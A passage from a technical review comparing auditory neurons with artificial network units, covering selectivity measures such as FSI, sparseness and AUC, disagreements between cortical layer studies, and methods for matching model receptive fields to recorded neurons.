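- **The excerpts have a mean of zero at every point.** If all the sounds have more energy at low frequencies, any two excerpts will resemble each other. The random excerpts correct for some of this, but subtracting the average of all the sounds beforehand is cleaner.
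- **The excerpts vary in many independent ways.** If they vary in only a few, the chance similarity differs widely from one set of 25 to the next, so a single unit's FSI says little.

Comparing each excerpt with the average of the other 24 removes this bias. Unrelated excerpts then score about 0, as they should. However, an average of 24 excerpts is noisy, and the noise lowers the similarity of excerpts that do share a feature. When the true value is 0.30, this method gives about 0.25 and the original method gives 0.36. Both estimates approach the true value, from opposite sides, as the number of excerpts grows.

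If the unit has 25 excerpts and the neuron has thousands, the modeller should therefore equalize the counts as well as hold out excerpts, preferably by raising the unit's count rather than discarding the neuron's spikes. For a neuron with 3,000 spikes, the modeller can draw 3,000 excerpts in proportion to the unit's activation, then leave out each excerpt in turn for both the unit and the neuron. With 3,000 excerpts, either method estimates a true value of 0.30 to within 0.001, provided the excerpts are independent.

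## Other measures of selectivity and why they disagree

The FSI depends on how closely the sounds that drive a cell resemble one another. Most studies of selectivity instead report how narrow a cell's frequency tuning is, how rarely it responds, how much more it responds to one category of sounds than to others, or how reliably its response identifies that category. A cell can score high on one of these measures and low on another even when the recording contains no error.

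### Tuning width

The oldest measure is the sharpness of tuning, also called the quality factor or Q:

$$Q=\frac{f_{\text{best}}}{f_{\text{high}}-f_{\text{low}}}.$$

The hypothetical 3 kHz unit from the first section has a Q of 3. If it responded from 1.5 to 6 kHz, its Q would be 0.67.

The measured bandwidth depends on how the experimenter finds its edges. *Columnar Connectivity and Laminar Processing in Cat Primary Auditory Cortex* takes them from the excitatory patch of an STRF measured with ripples. Montes-Lourido, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal selectivity to complex vocalization features emerges in the superficial layers*, played pure tones to guinea pigs and used the sound level that made each neuron fire fastest. Bandwidth also varied with best frequency in their neurons, so they corrected for this before comparing groups. Without that correction, two groups can seem to differ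 in bandwidth only because the sample from one included more high-frequency neurons.

Q also doesn't measure selectivity for timing or for combinations of frequencies. A neuron that fires only when energy at 1 kHz and 8 kHz arrives together may not respond to single tones, in which case its Q is undefined.

### Lifetime sparseness

Lifetime sparseness describes how unevenly a cell's responses are spread over a set of stimuli. If $r_i$ is the response to stimulus $i$ and there are $n$ stimuli, the activity fraction $A$ and the sparseness $S$ are

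$$A=\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2},\qquad S=\frac{1-A}{1-1/n}.$$

A neuron that fires 8, 0, 0 and 0 spikes per second to four sounds has an $A$ of 0.25 and an $S$ of 1. One that fires equally to all four has an $S$ of 0, and one that fires at rates of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has an $S$ of 0.36.

Spontaneous firing lowers the score. If the first neuron also fires 2 spikes per second regardless of the sound, its rates become 10, 2, 2 and 2, and its sparseness falls from 1 to 0.57, although the sounds affect it as before. Kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution lies in rare extreme values, avoids this problem because adding a constant to every response doesn't change it. On the usual scale, where a bell curve scores 0, an all-or-none cell that responds on half the trials scores $-2$, and one that responds on a twentieth of them scores 15.

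Montes-Lourido and colleagues computed both measures from single trials, which adds another ambiguity. A neuron that responds to every sound on one trial in twenty has the same distribution of responses as a neuron that responds on every trial to one sound in twenty. Most network units have no noise, so their high scores always reflect differences between stimuli.

### Category indices

Other measures use labels that the researcher has given to the stimuli, and the simplest of these is a count. In guinea pigs, Montes-Lourido and colleagues counted how many of eight types of guinea pig call each neuron responded to. Mesgarani, Cheung and colleagues (2014), in *Phonetic feature encoding in human superior temporal gyrus*, used a count for speech sounds. Their phoneme selectivity index for a given phoneme is the number of other phonemes, from 0 to 32, to which an electrode's response is significantly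 different. If the response to "s" differs significantly from the responses to 20 other phonemes, the index for "s" is 20. The index can rise with the length of the recording, because more data make more differences significant.

A second type of index divides a difference by a sum:

$$\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\mu_1+\mu_2}.$$

*Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* uses the index $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)/(\mu_1 + \mu_2)$ to compare a neuron's mean firing rates for two tones, so rates of 6 and 2 give 0.5. Morcos and colleagues used the same formula in 2018 to measure class selectivity in image networks. In their version, $\mu_1$ is a unit's mean activation for the class of images that activates it most, and $\mu_2$ is its mean activation for all other classes.

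Kim, Kim and Jeong (2024), in *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks*, used a $t$-statistic for music:

$$t=\frac{\mu_{\text{music}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{music}}^2/n_{\text{music}}+s_{\text{other}}^2/n_{\text{other}}}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation and $n$ the number of sounds. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 1.0 for music and 0.8 for other sounds, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. With 4,000 musical and 11,000 other clips, $t$ is 10.8. With a hundredth as many clips it is 1.1, though the unit is the same. The statistic can rank the units of one network on one set of sounds, but its size means little elsewhere.

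### Detection measures

Detection measures score how well a unit picks out members of a category. Precision is the share of the unit's responses that are to members, and the hit rate is the share of members that the unit responds to. Suppose 10 of 100 sounds are vowels and a unit responds to 4 of them and to 1 other sound. Its precision is 0.8 and its hit rate is 0.4. Precision depends on how common the category is. If vowels made up only 1% of the sounds, the same unit would have a precision of 0.27.

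The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the category activates the unit more than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counted as half. Chance level is 0.5 no matter how common the category is. The unit in the $t$-statistic example has an AUC of only 0.56 if its activations follow normal distributions, even when its $t$ is 10.8.

### Four units compared

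Consider a test with 10,000 sounds, of which 1,000 contain the vowel "ah", and four imaginary units that are either on or off:

- The *band unit* responds to half of all sounds, those with enough energy near 3 kHz.
- The *template unit* responds only to one speaker's "ah".
- The *scattered unit* responds to 100 sounds that have nothing in common.
- The *vowel unit* responds to "ah" from nearly any speaker, and to some other sounds.

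| | "Ah" sounds (of 1,000) | Other sounds (of 9,000) | Q | Sparseness | Class index | Precision | AUC | FSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band unit | 600 | 4,400 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Template unit | 250 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Scattered unit | 10 | 90 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Vowel unit | 900 | 450 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

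The values of Q are assumed results of a separate test with tones. The class index here compares "ah" with all other sounds. The FSI is the square root of the average similarity between two sounds that drive the unit, which is assumed to be 0.09, 0.64, 0 and 0.04. (For the scattered unit, this is the version that compares each sound with the average of the others. The ordinary version would give 0.10, because of the bias from small samples.)

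Each measure except precision ranks the four units in its own order. The band unit comes first by Q, the scattered unit by sparseness, the vowel unit by AUC, and the template unit by both the class index and the FSI. The scattered unit has the lowest FSI despite being the sparsest, because the few sounds it responds to are unrelated. The vowel unit is by far the best detector of "ah", but its FSI is below the band unit's because it responds to the vowel in many voices, which makes the sounds that drive it less similar to each other.

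Precision and the class index give the same order, and for on-off units they always will. If $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ the share of other sounds that make the unit respond, then in this test

$$\text{class index}=\frac{h-f}{h+f},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{h}{h+9f},\qquad \text{AUC}=\frac{1+h-f}{2}.$$

The class index and precision depend only on the ratio of $h$ to $f$. A unit that never responds to a wrong sound gets a perfect score on both even if, like the template unit, it misses most of the right ones. The AUC depends on the difference between $h$ and $f$, so missed sounds lower it.

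This problem affected early claims about image networks. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to units of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. One was precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one class. Precision and the class selectivity index often gave high scores to units that missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. Gale and colleagues found the same pattern in two later networks, among units that other researchers had called object detectors, and they recommended measures such as the hit rate and false-alarm rate. Their result concerns single units in image networks of that period. It does not show that the networks lacked information about objects, because many units can carry that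 information jointly.

### Cortical layers in the cat and the guinea pig

Two studies of the auditory cortex seem to disagree about where selectivity increases. Input from the thalamus arrives mainly in layer 4, and activity then passes to the superficial layers, 2 and 3. Atencio, Sharpee and Schreiner (2009), in *Hierarchical computation in the canonical auditory cortical circuit*, recorded from all layers of cat cortex at once and found that selectivity, measured by the FSI, was lower outside the middle layers. In guinea pigs, however, Montes-Lourido and colleagues found that the superficial neurons were more selective.

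The guinea pigs were awake and heard two examples of each of the eight call types, usually ten times each. The analysis covered 33 neurons in the thalamus, 67 in cortical layer 4 and 45 in the superficial layers. Half of the neurons in the thalamus and in layer 4 responded to seven or more types, while the median in the superficial layers was five. Nearly a third of the superficial neurons responded to only one or two types.

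These medians come from a procedure that searches each call for short periods of firing. When Montes-Lourido and colleagues instead averaged the firing rate over the whole call, the medians were six, six and three. Averaging makes brief responses look smaller. For example, 20 extra spikes per second for 100 milliseconds average out to 1 extra spike per second over a two-second call. The difference between cortical layers appears either way, but its size depends on the time window used to measure firing.

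The choice of measure may explain some of the conflict, since the guinea pig data show that measures can disagree even within the same recordings. When a superficial neuron and a layer 4 neuron are picked at random, the superficial one responds to fewer call types in about 72% of pairs, counting ties as half. The corresponding figure for tone bandwidth is 56%, which is not significantly different from chance. A study that reported only tone bandwidth would therefore have found no significant difference between these layers.

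The FSI could even rank a layer 4 neuron as more selective than a superficial neuron that responds to fewer types of call. Suppose the layer 4 neuron has a single filter and half of its spikes occur at random. Its FSI is 0.5, and it may respond to seven types of call because they all contain energy in its band. Suppose the superficial neuron responds without noise to any of nine unrelated patterns, all of which occur in one type of call. Its FSI is only 0.33, although it has the highest possible selectivity by the count of call types.

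Several findings suggest that superficial neurons respond to more complicated patterns. One guinea pig neuron preferred teeth chattering, and its STRF had excitatory patches at about 1 and 8 kHz and another at 8 kHz about 100 milliseconds away. A second neuron seemed to need at least two of several harmonically related frequencies, but different pairs were sufficient. A linear-nonlinear model with one STRF predicted new responses less well for superficial neurons than for those in layer 4. This may be partly due to a lack of data, because the calls lasted only about 35 seconds in total and a neuron that responds to one call provides few responses for fitting the model. In the cat, Atencio et al. (2012) found neurons with more than one filter both in the middle layers and outside them, so any difference between the layers is a matter of degree.

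Montes-Lourido and colleagues propose that each superficial neuron pools the output of several layer 4 neurons and responds only when the total crosses a high threshold. A high threshold raises the FSI of a neuron with one filter, so it would not by itself explain the lower FSI in the cat data. The proposal fits those data only if pooling also makes the neuron respond to several patterns.

The stimuli could add to the conflict, though neither study tested this directly. The cats in this work heard ripples, whose peaks are equally spaced in octaves. The harmonics of a voice are equally spaced in hertz, so the gap between neighbours shrinks from an octave between the first and second to about a fifth of an octave between the seventh and eighth. A ripple would therefore only partly match a neuron that needs several harmonics, giving it a low FSI, whereas calls contain the whole pattern. On the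 other hand, a neuron tested with only eight call types can look selective because the set leaves out other sounds it responds to.

Species is the hardest factor to assess because the studies also differed in whether the animals were awake, and the squirrel monkey recordings of Homma and colleagues suggest that wakefulness itself makes a difference. The guinea pigs were awake, but the cats in the 2010 study of connections between cortical layers, by two of the same researchers, were anaesthetised.

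*Laminar Organization of FM Direction Selectivity in the Primary Auditory Cortex* adds a third species and another measure, but does not settle the matter. It reports recordings from free-tailed bats that heard tones sweeping up or down in frequency. A neuron counted as selective for downward sweeps if upward sweeps produced less than a quarter of the response that downward sweeps did, which corresponds to 0.6 or more on a difference-over-sum index. Across 373 recorded neurons or small groups of neurons, this selectivity did not vary with cortical depth.

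The difference in measure is therefore the best-supported explanation, since changing the measure changes the result within one set of neurons and could reverse the order by itself. The stimulus is a plausible second cause. The results can be explained without a difference between cats and guinea pigs, and Montes-Lourido and colleagues cite reports of more complex superficial receptive fields in cats as consistent with their own findings. To separate the causes, a physiologist would have to play both ripples and calls to the same neurons and compute both measures for each type of sound. The comparison would also have to leave out the deep cortical layers, which the cat study included and the guinea pig study did not.

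Mutual information, the average amount by which a neuron's response reduces uncertainty about which call was played, can also change the order. In the guinea pigs it was lower on average in the superficial layers than in layer 4. Without noise, a neuron that responds to 1 of 16 calls and one that responds to the other 15 both carry 0.34 bits, because they divide the calls in the same way, but their sparseness is 1 and 0.07. When Montes-Lourido and colleagues computed information separately for each call, they found that superficial neurons carried a lot of information about a few calls, in short bursts, and that each spike carried more information than a spike in layer 4.

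### Music-selective units in a network trained without music

Researchers can run a controlled test of where a network unit's category preference comes from, because they decide what the network hears. Kim and colleagues trained networks to label ten-second clips from online videos with categories such as speech or barking. They removed from the training data every clip labelled as music and 507 clips that contained music but were not labelled as music. They then computed the music $t$-statistic for each of the 256 units in a late layer and called the top 32 (12.5%) music-selective.

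That threshold is relative, so it would select 32 units in any network of this size, even one with random weights. The evidence of selectivity comes from clips that were not used to choose the units. On those clips, the units' average response to music was 2.07 times their response to other sounds. The difference between the two responses divided by their sum is about 0.35, which is a clear preference for music but far from an exclusive one.

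Kim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The preference for music remained when all clips had the same average amplitude and when music was quieter than the rest, so loudness was not responsible. Gabor filters chosen by the same rule reached a ratio of only 1.12. On a separate set of 165 natural sounds, the ratio was 1.88 for networks trained without music, 1.61 for networks trained with it and 1.03 for untrained networks. In this design, the preference therefore requires training on natural sounds, but those sounds need not include music. Human brain scans using the same 165 sounds had revealed a component of the auditory cortex's response that favours music, and this component responded less to other sounds than the units did.

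Speech shares rhythm and harmonics with music, so training on speech might have produced the preference for music. When speech was also removed from the training data, the ratio fell to 1.77, but the preference remained. In those networks, speech-selective units identified by the same procedure had a ratio of only 1.31, so the preference for an untrained category is not equally strong for every category.

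Kim and colleagues also cut music into short segments and rearranged them, which preserves brief sounds but destroys longer patterns. The units' response fell from 0.77 for intact music to 0.60 with 50-millisecond segments, but did not change with segments of 400 milliseconds or more. Rearranging other sounds also lowered the response, though segment length had a weaker effect, so the units' sensitivity to order is not specific to music. In networks that had memorised clips with random labels, the top 12.5% of units responded about equally at all segment lengths. Sensitivity to order thus depended on learning categories that apply to new sounds. Silencing the music-selective units also made the networks worse at detecting other sounds.

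The selectivity of single units may reveal little about a whole model layer. Even the highest-ranked Gabor filters were barely selective for music, yet a linear classifier that used all the filters separated music from other sounds with an average precision of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the trained network's units and 0.27 by chance. The full set of filters therefore contained most of the information needed to recognise music.

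## Matching the receptive fields of model units to those of neurons

A researcher who has estimated receptive fields for both units and neurons still has to decide what counts as a match. From the loosest method to the strictest, the researcher can:

1. show that some units look like some neurons;
2. compare the distributions of numbers taken from the receptive fields, such as modulation rate or bandwidth;
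3. compute a distance between the two populations, which also allows several models to be ranked;
4. show units and neurons the same stimuli and fit the same tuning model to both.

A model can pass a loose test and fail a stricter one. Most comparisons in hearing research use the looser methods, and the clearest example of the strictest method comes from vision research.

### Chosen examples

In *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, Carlson, Ming and DeWeese apply to speech the approach that Olshausen and Field used for photographs. Their model reconstructs 216-millisecond pieces of speech, from recordings in about 30 languages, using as few elements of a learned dictionary as possible. They compressed the 6,400 values in each piece (256 frequencies at 25 time points) to 200 and trained dictionaries of 100 to 800 elements.

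The result depended strongly on the input and the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 100 elements trained on cochleagrams contained mostly smooth, simple patterns, such as a single frequency band or a stack of harmonics. Larger dictionaries trained on spectrograms also contained sweeps flanked by suppression and checkerboards of four to nine excitatory and suppressive patches. Carlson and colleagues compared such elements with a dozen published STRFs, nine of them from the inferior colliculus of cats, gerbils and bats, and the shapes are very similar.

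However, they picked the pairs by eye, and a dictionary of 800 elements offers many chances of a good pair. The pairs also don't show how common each shape is in the model or the brain. One class of elements, a broadband checkerboard that lasts for many cycles, has no known counterpart among neurons. Carlson and colleagues suggest that physiologists may have missed such neurons by mostly using sounds near a neuron's best frequency. The pairs match only in shape, since the neurons often prefer higher frequencies than the elements and operate on different time scales. Carlson and colleagues attribute these differences to the difference between human speech and the sounds that matter to cats and rodents.

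The other comparison covers a whole dictionary. In the cat's inferior colliculus, neurons that prefer fast modulations in time tend to prefer coarse modulations across frequency. The 800 elements trained on spectrograms showed the same trade-off, while the 100 trained on cochleagrams did not. The two dictionaries differ in both size and input, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference produced the trade-off. The spectrogram is also the less realistic model of the ear, so a better match to neurons does not mean that every part of the model is more realistic.

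### Receptive fields derived without learning

Lindeberg and Friberg (2015), in *Idealized Computational Models for Auditory Receptive Fields*, obtained similar shapes without training data. They asked which filters an auditory system could use if the filters had to be linear and respond to a sound the same way whenever it occurs. A change in the sound's pitch or speed also had to change the responses predictably, and smoothing could never create new peaks.

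These requirements leave a small family of filters. For a system that has access only to the past, each filter starts from

$$h(t;\tau)\,g(\nu-vt;\,s),$$

where $t$ is time and $\nu$ is the logarithm of frequency. The function $g$ is a bell-shaped curve across frequency, with a width set by $s$. The function $h$ is the response of a chain of leaky integrators, and $\tau$ sets its duration. The number $v$ says how fast the preferred frequency slides up or down. The receptive fields are this function and its derivatives. A derivative in time turns a single excitatory patch into excitation followed, further into the past, by inhibition, which is the pattern of an onset neuron. A second derivative in frequency, with its sign reversed, gives an excitatory band with inhibition on both sides.

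Lindeberg and Friberg report good qualitative similarity between their theory's receptive fields and those of neurons in the inferior colliculus and primary auditory cortex, some of them recorded in the same studies that Carlson and colleagues used. But without further assumptions, the theory does not predict how many neurons should have each shape, because $\tau$, $s$ and $v$ are free to vary. Recordings of single neurons could still contradict it, for example if many neurons had two unrelated frequency bands.

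### Separability and modulation rates

Besides modulation rate and bandwidth, researchers compare the separability of STRFs. An STRF is separable if it is the product of one frequency profile and one time profile, so that the neuron has the same time course at every frequency, apart from its size and sign. To measure this, one writes the STRF as a matrix $K$ with a row for each frequency and a column for each delay, and applies singular value decomposition:

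$$K=\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0.$$

Each term is a frequency profile $\mathbf{u}_i$ times a time profile $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The usual separability index is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

Despite the name, a low index means high separability. For example, with two frequencies and two delays, a neuron whose receptive field has the rows $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$ responds to onsets in both channels and has an index of 0. A neuron that prefers a sweep from one channel to the other might have the rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Its two singular values are equal, so its index is 0.5. In Lindeberg and Friberg's family, the index is 0 when $v=0$ and positive otherwise.

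Carlin and Elhilali (2013), in *Sustained Firing of Model Central Auditory Neurons Yields a Discriminative Spectro-temporal Representation*, used this index to test a model with a different goal. Some auditory neurons keep firing for as long as their preferred sound lasts. Carlin and Elhilali therefore trained 400 linear filters to keep their responses strong over time, by maximising

$$J=\sum_{k}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}w_\tau\,\big\langle r_k^2(t)\,r_k^2(t-\tau)\big\rangle,$$

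where $r_k$ is the response of filter $k$ and the weights $w_\tau$ shrink as the gap $\tau$ grows. The responses also had to have equal variance and be uncorrelated, or all the filters would have become the same. The training sound lasted three minutes, half of it speech and the rest animal calls and outdoor noises.

For comparison, they used 1,586 STRFs from the auditory cortex of awake ferrets, half measured with speech and half with synthetic ripples, along with published averages from anaesthetised animals:

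| | Model | Ferret cortex, awake | Ferret cortex, anaesthetised | Cat cortex | Cat thalamus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability index | 0.26 | 0.37 | about 0.25 | – | – |
| Best modulation rate in time (cycles per second) | 23.9 | 9.5 | – | about 16 | about 30 |
| Best modulation rate across frequency (cycles per octave) | 1.40 | 0.47 | – | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The model's average separability index almost exactly matches that of one ferret data set but differs from that of the other. Noise alone could account for the gap between the two data sets. On the awake ferret STRFs' grid of 25 frequencies and 11 delays, pure noise has an index of about 0.78. If the true average were 0.25, noise that made up a fifth of the power of the estimated STRFs would raise it to about 0.37. The model's filters have a finer grid, on which pure noise has an index of about 0.93, so their values are not strictly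 comparable with those of the awake ferret STRFs.

The modulation rates match less well. The model's average temporal modulation rate lies between those of the cat's cortex and thalamus but is two and a half times that of the awake ferrets. Its average spectral modulation rate is more than twice every recorded value. Differences between the grids may contribute here too. The ferret STRFs span 110 milliseconds, which is too short for a full cycle of any modulation slower than about 9 per second. With five channels per octave, they also cannot represent modulations finer than 2.5 cycles per octave, while the model's limit is twice that. Reducing the model's filters to the ferret grid before measuring them would show how much of the mismatch remains.

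Carlin and Elhilali's filters depended on the constraint as well as the goal of sustained firing. When they required the filters to be orthogonal, instead of requiring uncorrelated responses, the same goal produced filters tuned to slower modulations. A mismatch in modulation rate between model filters and neurons is therefore weak evidence against that goal.

Carlin and Elhilali also trained filters for sparse responses. They ranked the models by comparing each model's distribution of similarities between nearest neighbours with the distribution among the recorded STRFs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.80 and 0.85 for the two versions of the sustained model and 1.05 for the sparse one. They caution that these numbers are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Most of the sparse model's filters were noisy, unlike the structured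 elements that Carlson and colleagues found, so its poor score may reflect this way of producing sparseness rather than sparse coding in general.

### Prediction of future sound

Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, trained a network to predict the next 15 milliseconds of a cochleagram from the previous 200. The training set was about 1.3 hours of natural sound, more than half of it speech. With $\hat v$ for the predicted values and $v$ for the true ones, training minimised

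$$E=\big\langle(\hat v-v)^2\big\rangle+\lambda\sum|w|,$$

where the sum runs over all the network's weights. This penalty favours networks that use few connections, whereas sparse coding favours few active units. Of the 1,600 hidden units in the network that predicted best, 167 kept weights well above zero. Singer and colleagues compared these units' input weights with the STRFs of 114 single neurons or small groups of neurons from the auditory cortex of five anaesthetised ferrets that heard natural sounds.

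Like the neurons, the prediction units are most sensitive to recent sound, unlike the units of a sparse coding model trained on the same sounds. In both the prediction units and the neurons, a brief stretch of recent sound often has an excitatory effect, and a longer stretch before it has an inhibitory one. The prediction units match the neurons less closely in frequency because they respond to narrower ranges.

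To quantify the match, Singer and colleagues measured how far the excitatory and inhibitory parts of each receptive field extend in time and frequency. For each of these four spans, they computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for units and neurons, and averaged the four. They repeated this for 55 combinations of network size and $\lambda$. The networks that predicted sound best were also the most similar to the neurons ($r^2 = 0.8$). In the sparse coding model, better sound reconstruction was not associated with greater similarity.

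The relation between prediction error and similarity to the cortex is more informative than one good match, because prediction error can be used to choose a network without looking at the neurons. But the 55 networks are not independent evidence, because similar settings produce similar networks. The receptive fields became disordered when the penalty was too small and shrank to points when it was too large. Either extreme could make a network worse at prediction and less like the cortex for separate reasons.

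Singer and colleagues chose the sparse coding model's settings to match the neurons as closely as possible, which favours that model. But they compared the neurons' filters with the sparse model's patterns and with the prediction network's filters, which favours the prediction network. They also penalised the sum of absolute weights both when estimating the neurons' STRFs and when training the prediction network. This penalty favours compact fields, so part of the resemblance between the network and the neurons may come from using it for both.

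Singer and colleagues trained a similar network on video, and it developed fields like those of simple cells in the visual cortex. They called a visual unit inseparable if its second singular value was at least half its first, which corresponds to an index of at least 0.2. By this rule, 969 of the 1,600 units were inseparable and 631 were separable. The visual cortex also contains neurons of both kinds.

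### Distances between whole populations

Comparing one property at a time can miss how properties are combined in each neuron. Suppose half the neurons have fields that are narrow in frequency and long in time, and the other half have fields that are broad and short. In the model, half the units have narrow, short fields and half have broad, long ones. The units and neurons have the same distributions of frequency span and time span, so both Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are 0, even though no unit has the same combination of spans as any neuron.

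One can avoid this by matching whole tuning curves. The simplest way is to pair each neuron with the unit most similar to it, but this favours large models, which have more units to choose from. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, propose a stricter rule. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the responses of neuron $i$ to a set of stimuli and $\mathbf{y}_j$ the responses of unit $j$ to the same stimuli. The distance is

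$$d=\sqrt{\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert^2},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of the matching given to the pair. The shares of each of the $N_x$ neurons must add up to $1/N_x$, and those of each of the $N_y$ units to $1/N_y$. Every neuron and every unit therefore has to find partners. With equal numbers of neurons and units, the best solution pairs them one to one. One can also use the same shares to average the correlations between partners.

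Suppose a recording contains one neuron tuned to 1 kHz and one tuned to 3 kHz, with uncorrelated responses. A model has 99 units identical to the first neuron and one identical to the second. Pairing each neuron with its best unit gives a perfect average correlation of 1. Soft matching gives 0.51, because nearly half of the matching weight falls on pairs of the 3 kHz neuron with 1 kHz units. The lower score is correct if the proportions matter, but an electrode does not sample neurons evenly, so a low score can also reflect a biased recording.

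Many common similarity measures do not depend on the tuning of single units. Replacing two units with their sum and difference, suitably scaled, changes the tuning of each unit but not the result. Khosla and Williams found that the tuning of single units is preserved above chance in deep layers of both artificial and biological networks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) discusses whether a comparison of model and brain should require single units to match in tuning or allow any linear map between a model layer and a brain area.

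*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching to all of a model's layers and several brain regions at once. One of its controls pairs the layers at random but still matches the units within each pair as well as possible. The paper predicts that this control will score reasonably well, which suggests that flexible matching of units can produce a decent score even for the wrong layer.

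### Choices left to the analyst

The sign of a hidden unit's receptive field is arbitrary in Singer's network, because reversing the signs of the unit's input and output weights and adjusting its constants leaves the predictions unchanged. Singer and colleagues chose signs that gave every unit leading excitation because the neurons have it. This is reasonable, but it means the leading excitation cannot count as a success of the model. Carlson and colleagues reversed elements according to their skewness, to reflect how the model used them. Reversing an element turns an onset pattern into an offset pattern, so the rule determines which class of neuron the element can match.

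Using signed rather than absolute correlations to match units can change a conclusion. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests whether a language model's own units match brain scans better than random mixtures of those units do. It pairs units with small volumes of brain tissue by the absolute value of their correlation. With signed correlations, one advantage of the model's own units became marginal. The study traces this to GPT-2 XL, where all the units in the late layers share a component of the same sign. Random mixtures can have either sign, which makes them easier to match.

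Signals take time to reach the cortex, so Singer and colleagues removed the most recent 10 milliseconds from every neuron's STRF. To group STRFs into classes, Carlin and Elhilali used the largest absolute correlation between two STRFs over all shifts in time and frequency. By this measure, an onset neuron and an offset neuron with the same bandwidth and timing can count as identical.

**Discarded units.** Leaving out the 1,433 inactive units of Singer's network does no harm, because they barely affect its predictions. When Singer and colleagues compared inhibitory spans, they left out 44 active units with almost no inhibition, so the comparison does not show that a quarter of the active units lack the inhibition typical of the neurons. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* presented tones from 100 to 7,000 Hz to its audio network and kept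 only units whose responses differed reliably between frequencies. Neighbouring units tended to prefer similar frequencies, as neighbouring sites in the human auditory cortex do, but this finding applies only to the units that were kept.

The table above shows that how well a model matches neurons depends heavily on which recordings the researcher picks. A best rate of 23.9 cycles per second matches the cat data fairly well but the awake ferret data poorly. Naming the comparison data before training the model would prevent the researcher from later choosing the animal that fits.

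### The same shapes for units and V4 neurons

Showing units and neurons the same stimuli removes several of these choices. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) did this for V4, an area midway along the visual pathway. Many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain position on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Physiologists had measured this in 109 macaque neurons, using 362 stimuli made by rotating 51 simple shapes. Pospisil and colleagues presented the same shapes to 22,096 units of the image network AlexNet.

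They then fitted the tuning model that describes the neurons. For a point on the outline with curvature $c$ and angular position $\theta$, the model multiplies two bell-shaped curves:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right).$$

The fit gives each neuron or unit a preferred curvature $\mu_c$, a preferred position $\mu_a$ and a tolerance for each. The correlation between the fitted and actual responses shows how good the fit is.

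From the second convolutional layer onwards, the median correlation was somewhat higher for the units than for the neurons, but correcting for noise in the neurons' responses raised their median above that of every layer. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the tuning model does not fit arbitrary responses well.

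When the same analysis was repeated on an untrained network with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the upper range found in V4 and in the trained network. The architecture alone therefore produces some apparent curvature tuning, but the best matches require training.

A V4 neuron also keeps its preferences when a shape moves within its receptive field. One unit in the second convolutional layer had a correlation of 0.78 with the tuning model but did not keep its preferences. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its responses to the individual shapes were almost unrelated to those at the centre. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight main layers had median invariance close to or above that of 39 V4 neurons from another study. The untrained network had the same architecture but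 much lower invariance.

The unit that did best on both tests scored 0.91 for invariance and 0.77 for the curvature fit, where 1 is perfect. The best scores among the neurons were 0.97 and 0.80, but they come from different neurons in different studies, so no single neuron is known to reach both.

Pospisil and colleagues also looked for the unit that best predicted each neuron's responses directly. On shapes not used in the fit, the curvature model predicted 56 neurons better and the best unit predicted 53 better. Only 21 of these differences were statistically significant, 11 favouring the curvature model and 10 favouring the unit. Choosing the best of thousands of units therefore gave no overall advantage over the curvature model, which has five adjustable parameters, including one for the size of the response.

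The units' responses to photographs differed in ways that their responses to the shapes had not shown. Many well-fitted units in the second convolutional layer responded to lines and textures anywhere in a photograph, not specifically to the outlines of objects. Units in the middle layers more often responded to outlines. In the last layers, the curvature-tuned units responded at least four times as strongly to the best photograph as to the best shape, so curvature accounts for only part of what those units respond to. Nobody had tested the V4 neurons with as many photographs, and those neurons might also prefer colours or textures that the white shapes lack.

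### Models fitted to recordings

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses digital twins, networks trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons. Each output of a digital twin corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers can compare the two without searching for a matching unit.

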